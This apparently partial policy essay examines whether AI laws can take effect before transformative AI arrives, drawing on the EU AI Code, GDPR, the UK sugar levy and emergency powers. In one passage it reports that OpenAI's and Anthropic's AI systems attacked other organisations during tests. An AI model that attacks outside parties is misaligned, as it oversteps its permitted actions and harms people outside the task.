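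Ord thinks governments prepare too little for an early arrival, and that people who already specialise in AI risk may prepare too little for a late one. Another commenter disagrees about the specialists, because so few of them work on delaying transformative AI, and a delay would help most if it were close. A government might adopt some measures without first deciding whether to plan for 2028 or 2050. For example, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, published in August, makes 23 recommendations that it calls "low-regret".

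## What a law is worth if transformative AI comes first

A law that binds too late can still do some good. Companies may comply before anyone can fine them, and officials may be able to use some of its powers long before its last duties begin. It can also do harm, for example by leading people to assume that the danger is under control. When the law is slow and transformative AI is forecast to arrive soon, these effects matter almost as much as the chance that the law binds in time.

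To see why, suppose a law does one unit of good if it binds before transformative AI and v units if it does not. Once it has passed, its expected value is

P(T > L) + (1 − P(T > L)) × v

where P(T > L) is again the chance that the law binds first. The table uses the constant-hazard chances for a law that takes five years.

| Median date | v = 0.1 | v = 0 | v = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
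| Mid-2030 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| October 2032 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Mid-2050 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

If the median date for transformative AI is mid-2028, the law is worth about ten times as much when v is 0.1 as when v is −0.1, but if the median is 2050, v hardly changes the law's value. Nobody has measured v for an AI law, and the best evidence on one part of it, early compliance, comes from other fields.

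### Who signed the EU Code of Practice

By 1 August 2025, three weeks after the Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, 26 companies had signed it, Euronews reports. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM were among the first. The Commission could not fine any of the signatories for another year. Meta refused to sign, calling the Code too restrictive and saying it set Europe "down the wrong path", according to TechInformed.

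The list has since become shorter. An early version from the European Commission had 28 names, and the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. Eight small organisations had gone and one had joined, but all the large developers remained. No major Chinese developer was on either list.

Companies had reasons to sign besides the fear of fines. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than it offers companies that prove compliance another way. Meta did sign a separate code on how to mark AI-generated content, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. The European Commission says about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, days before the duty to mark such content began.

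A company may have signed the EU's GPAI Code of Practice without changing its behaviour. For each safety measure in a draft of the Code, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* collects relevant passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Where the Code matches what companies already did, signing it changed little. The paper relies on companies' own descriptions of their practices and does not judge whether they comply.

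The duty to publish a summary of training data is the easiest for outsiders to check, and the Commission had to write to more than 30 companies about it. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that several major developers seemed slow to comply and that their disclosures remained vague. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI explained how its safety work matched the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Enforcement began a few days later.

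Parts of the Code were also hard to follow precisely. One commitment requires developers of the most advanced models to decide who in the company oversees risks, who owns them, who monitors them and who checks that the whole system works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how developers should interpret this commitment and what they should do first, but it came out in October, 15 months after the Code.

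### Evidence from privacy law and a sugar tax

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), allows a larger test. The Commission proposed it in January 2012, the EU adopted it in spring 2016, and authorities could enforce it from 25 May 2018, so companies had two years to prepare. Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, scanned the 500 most popular websites in each of the 28 member states, 6,759 in all, about once a month. They used archived copies to see how the privacy policies had looked since 2016.

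Half of the websites updated their policies in the month before the deadline, and 15% had made no change since the EU adopted the law. Most of the changes were to text. The average policy grew from 2,145 words in March 2016 to 3,603 in late May 2018, and the share of sites with a cookie notice rose from 46% in January to 62% in May. But sites still used about 3.5 outside tracking services on average, as in January, and only 37 sites began to wait for a visitor's explicit consent before tracking.

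The study had no comparison group of sites unaffected by the law, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. It also ended in autumn 2018, before any authority had imposed a very large fine. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (2018) points out that Degeling and colleagues looked for legal terms in the policies and did not analyse in depth whether the meaning had changed.

British drinks makers changed their products as well as their labels. In March 2016 the government announced a levy on sugary soft drinks, to start in April 2018. Manufacturers would pay 18 pence a litre for drinks with 5 to 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, and 24 pence for anything sweeter. In *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020) analysed 209,637 observations of drinks on supermarket websites from September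 2015 to February 2019. They estimated what would have happened without the levy by extending the trend from before the announcement, and ran the same analysis on exempt fruit juices and milk drinks.

Before the announcement, 52% of the drinks in the taxed categories had enough sugar to incur the levy. The table shows the percentage-point change in that share compared with the earlier trend.

| Date | Taxed categories | Exempt drinks |
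|---|---|---|
| 50 days after the announcement | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| 50 days before the levy began | −19.5 | −5.8 |
| 50 days after the levy began | −30.7 | −6.9 |
| February 2019 | −33.8 | −7.9 |

Even after subtracting the fall among exempt drinks, slightly more than half of the total change came at least 50 days before anyone had to pay. *Labelling changes in response to a tax on sugar-sweetened beverages* supports this account, reporting that only two supermarket chains had publicly said they would gradually cut sugar before the announcement, but many companies did so during the two-year wait. But *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy*, which tracked one large supermarket until March 2020, found that the share of eligible drinks below the threshold also jumped by eight percentage points when the levy began.

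Scarborough and colleagues also found a cluster of drinks with just under 5 grams of sugar. An AI developer could respond to a compute threshold the same way, by training a model with slightly less compute than the threshold.

The levy probably had more effect before it applied because manufacturers were almost certain to pay it. A website that kept its trackers ran only some risk that an authority would investigate. In simple terms, a company has a financial reason to prepare early if

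a × d × F > c

Here a is the chance that the duty starts on the planned date, d is the chance of getting caught, F is the penalty and c is the money the company saves by waiting. Suppose the penalty is €100 million, the chance of getting caught is 20% and waiting saves €10 million. If the duty is certain to start on time, the expected penalty is €20 million, so the company prepares. If the company thinks there is only a 40% chance of that, the expected penalty is €8 million, so it waits.

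When legislators postpone a duty, as the EU did with its high-risk rules, or repeal it before it binds, as Colorado did, they make companies less likely to comply early. Companies may also take the next start date less seriously.

A duty to publish a safety plan resembles the GDPR's duty to publish a privacy policy. Outsiders can see whether the document exists but not whether staff follow it. A duty on AI companies would work more like the levy if outsiders could measure compliance, for instance from a cloud provider's records of computing use.

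### Powers, information and staff for an emergency

Before August 2026, the European Commission could see unreleased models only if companies agreed. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI let the Commission use one, but that the Commission had no access at the time to Anthropic's Mythos, which could potentially exploit software weaknesses. In August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, the AI Act gave the Commission a legal right to demand documents and test models.

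By early October, Henna Virkkunen had confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests for information, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). So the Commission could question even companies that had never signed the Code. It had these powers because legislators had agreed on them in 2023, long before anyone knew about this kind of attack.

Older laws not written for AI can also supply powers to oversee it. The Institute for Law & AI surveyed these powers in a memo, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, which ranks the Defense Production Act first. Congress passed the Act during the Korean War to secure military supplies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 apparently relied on the Act's power to collect information to make developers report on their most capable models, including safety test results.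 The Commerce Department began requiring reports within three months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The Act had other provisions that could matter in an AI emergency:

- The president could approve voluntary agreements between companies, which gave them a defence against antitrust suits. The memo suggests that companies could use one to pause or pace the growth of training runs.
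- Agency heads could hire people outside the normal civil service process and pay them more.
- Agencies could train a reserve of outside executives to take government posts in an emergency.
- The president could tell companies which contracts to fulfil first and, in theory, decide who received scarce goods such as AI chips.

The first provision would suit the industry-wide pause that Lifland and colleagues want, because competing companies might otherwise fear being sued for agreeing to slow down.

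The same memo gives reasons to doubt how useful such powers are. No reserve units were active, and underfunding and mismanagement had hampered the programme since the Cold War. No president had used the power to allocate goods since the Cold War, even during the pandemic. The Act was due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it, as it had several times before. The institute also gives "no" as its short answer to whether existing powers could support a full licensing system for frontier AI.

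A legal power held in reserve is also useless if the president does not want to use it. The work of technical staff depends less on the president's judgement, since they can keep testing models and warning colleagues regardless. Britain's AI Security Institute does this without any statutory power over companies, so a government can build a technical team without a law, though it needs one to make an uncooperative company answer questions.

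### Model text, insurance and lawsuits

Legislators who have to act quickly often copy existing laws. In December 2025, New York's governor agreed to bring the RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53, which was less than three months old. After a disaster, tested legislative text could save Congress weeks of drafting, as ready-made plans did in earlier crises.

The New York case also shows the drawback of copying, because the copied wording replaced a ban on risky releases. A weak law can become the standard text simply because it has passed. Others can also copy a bill that has not become law, so drafters could get much of the benefit of copying by publishing a good model bill.

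A law might also influence courts, insurers and investors before it applies. A judge deciding whether a developer was careless could consider what the industry's own code recommends or what a new statute will soon require. An insurer could ask to see a safety plan before selling cover, and an investor could put a lower value on a company that will soon face expensive duties. These effects are plausible, but there is little direct evidence of them for AI laws.

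Another report from the Institute for Law & AI, *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, recommends strict liability for some AI harms, which means that a company pays even if it was not careless, and compulsory insurance for certain uses. Insurers would then have a reason to check how safely their customers behave, but they would first need new methods for estimating AI risks. The report treats the worst risks as uninsurable. For those it proposes larger punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. But a court can order a company to pay only after something has gone wrong, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

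### How a late law can do harm

Penalties designed for ordinary companies may not deter one that expects a decisive lead over its rivals. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of yearly turnover, or about 11 days of sales. The Commission can also take a model off the European market, but that would not deter a developer that uses its best model only for its own research.

European officials may not control access to the models. Anthropic cut off access to two models in June to comply with an American order. Virkkunen, the EU's tech chief, responded that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026).

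The developer's own government has much more leverage, because it can send police to an office or cut the power to a data centre. A company would need an enormous lead to ignore the state it operates in. The more likely danger may be that the state supports the company and chooses not to enforce the law.

A law can also reassure people without making them safer. Governor Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code's safety chapter, and about a year later both disclosed that their AI had attacked other organisations during tests. Their signatures were therefore not proof that they had their AI under control. The Commission did not become complacent, however, and asked both companies for information.

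The risk seems greatest when a law requires a safety plan but no independent party checks the plan. The usual remedy is "rigorous third-party assessment", as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls it.

A weak law may prevent a stronger one, either directly by overriding state laws, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act would, or indirectly if legislators come to consider the subject settled. The state laws are some evidence against the indirect effect, since Illinois added mandatory audits less than a year after California passed SB 53 without them. But the 1986 email rule survived for decades although almost nobody still defended it.

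In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, written shortly after the veto of SB 1047, the policy researcher Anton Leicht (2024) argues that early laws use up political support. He says a law against future dangers imposes paperwork now but makes nobody's life noticeably better for years. To win votes for it, campaigners describe vivid scenarios, and they lose credibility if the harm does not soon appear. His example is AI-designed pathogens, which some officials came to regard as more urgent than the evidence justified. The fight also unites opponents, leaving them better prepared for the next bill.

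Leicht would have put the effort into government institutes that study AI safety. They can build expertise without much opposition, and their advice will be influential when the dangers become more concrete.

Events since then support part of Leicht's case. Britain's institute has grown and has tested important models before release, while the EU has postponed some of the duties that made its Act unpopular. But California still had enough support for an AI law after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and he signed SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 1047 may even have helped SB 53, through the expert report that followed the veto. Institutes have political problems too. In 2024, Leicht already worried that the American institute's ties to Biden's executive order made it vulnerable.

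Uuk's point that officials can update the Code addresses the objection that an early law will fit the wrong systems. It doesn't resolve Leicht's political objection, because a rule that is easy to update may be just as unpopular as one that is hard to update.

### Sudden and gradual arrival

How far each argument holds depends on how long the transition lasts. Suppose transformative AI begins to arrive in mid-2028. If the transition takes 18 months, as in Gan's model, it ends around the start of 2030. An EU law drafted in December 2026 that moved at the AI Act's pace would become enforceable in March 2032, more than two years after the transition ended. If the transition takes six years, the same law would be enforceable for a little more than the last two years of the transition.

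The existing AI Act would do better under both assumptions. Experience with the Digital Services Act suggests a first fine around November 2028. That would leave little more than a year of an 18-month transition, or over five years of a six-year one.

| Argument | Arrival within months | Arrival spread over years |
|---|---|---|
| Companies comply early | Only changes they have already made count | Compliance grows as each start date approaches |
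| Officials can use its powers and staff | Only powers already in force help | Officials have time to hire and gain experience |
| Later bills can copy its text | Useful only for an emergency bill | Useful for several rounds of laws |
| Insurers and courts adjust | Almost no effect | Some effect |
| A leading developer is beyond enforcement | Strong objection | Weaker, because rivals and officials have time to react |
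| The law gives false assurance | Strong objection | Weaker, if incidents reveal the problem |
| The law blocks a better one or uses up support | Weak objection | Strong objection |

The last row goes the opposite way from the two objections above it. Saving political support for a later bill makes sense only if there will be time for one, as Leicht acknowledges. His case assumes that the dangers will grow fairly smoothly and produce warnings, and he accepts that it is less persuasive if they increase suddenly. He thinks campaigners who saw 2023 and 2024 as their only chance should have pushed even harder for binding rules.

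Someone who expects transformative AI to arrive suddenly should worry less about whether the current bill will get in the way of the next one and more about whether it gives officials a power they can use from the day it is signed. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would give them such a power, but its licensed verifiers would not. If transformative AI takes years to arrive, a bad clause does more damage because it could still be blocking better rules in 2032.

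A gradual transition over six years would give officials time to bring a first case and, if they lost, correct the rule. Enforcement could still fall behind, because the models would keep changing and legislators could postpone the duties again.
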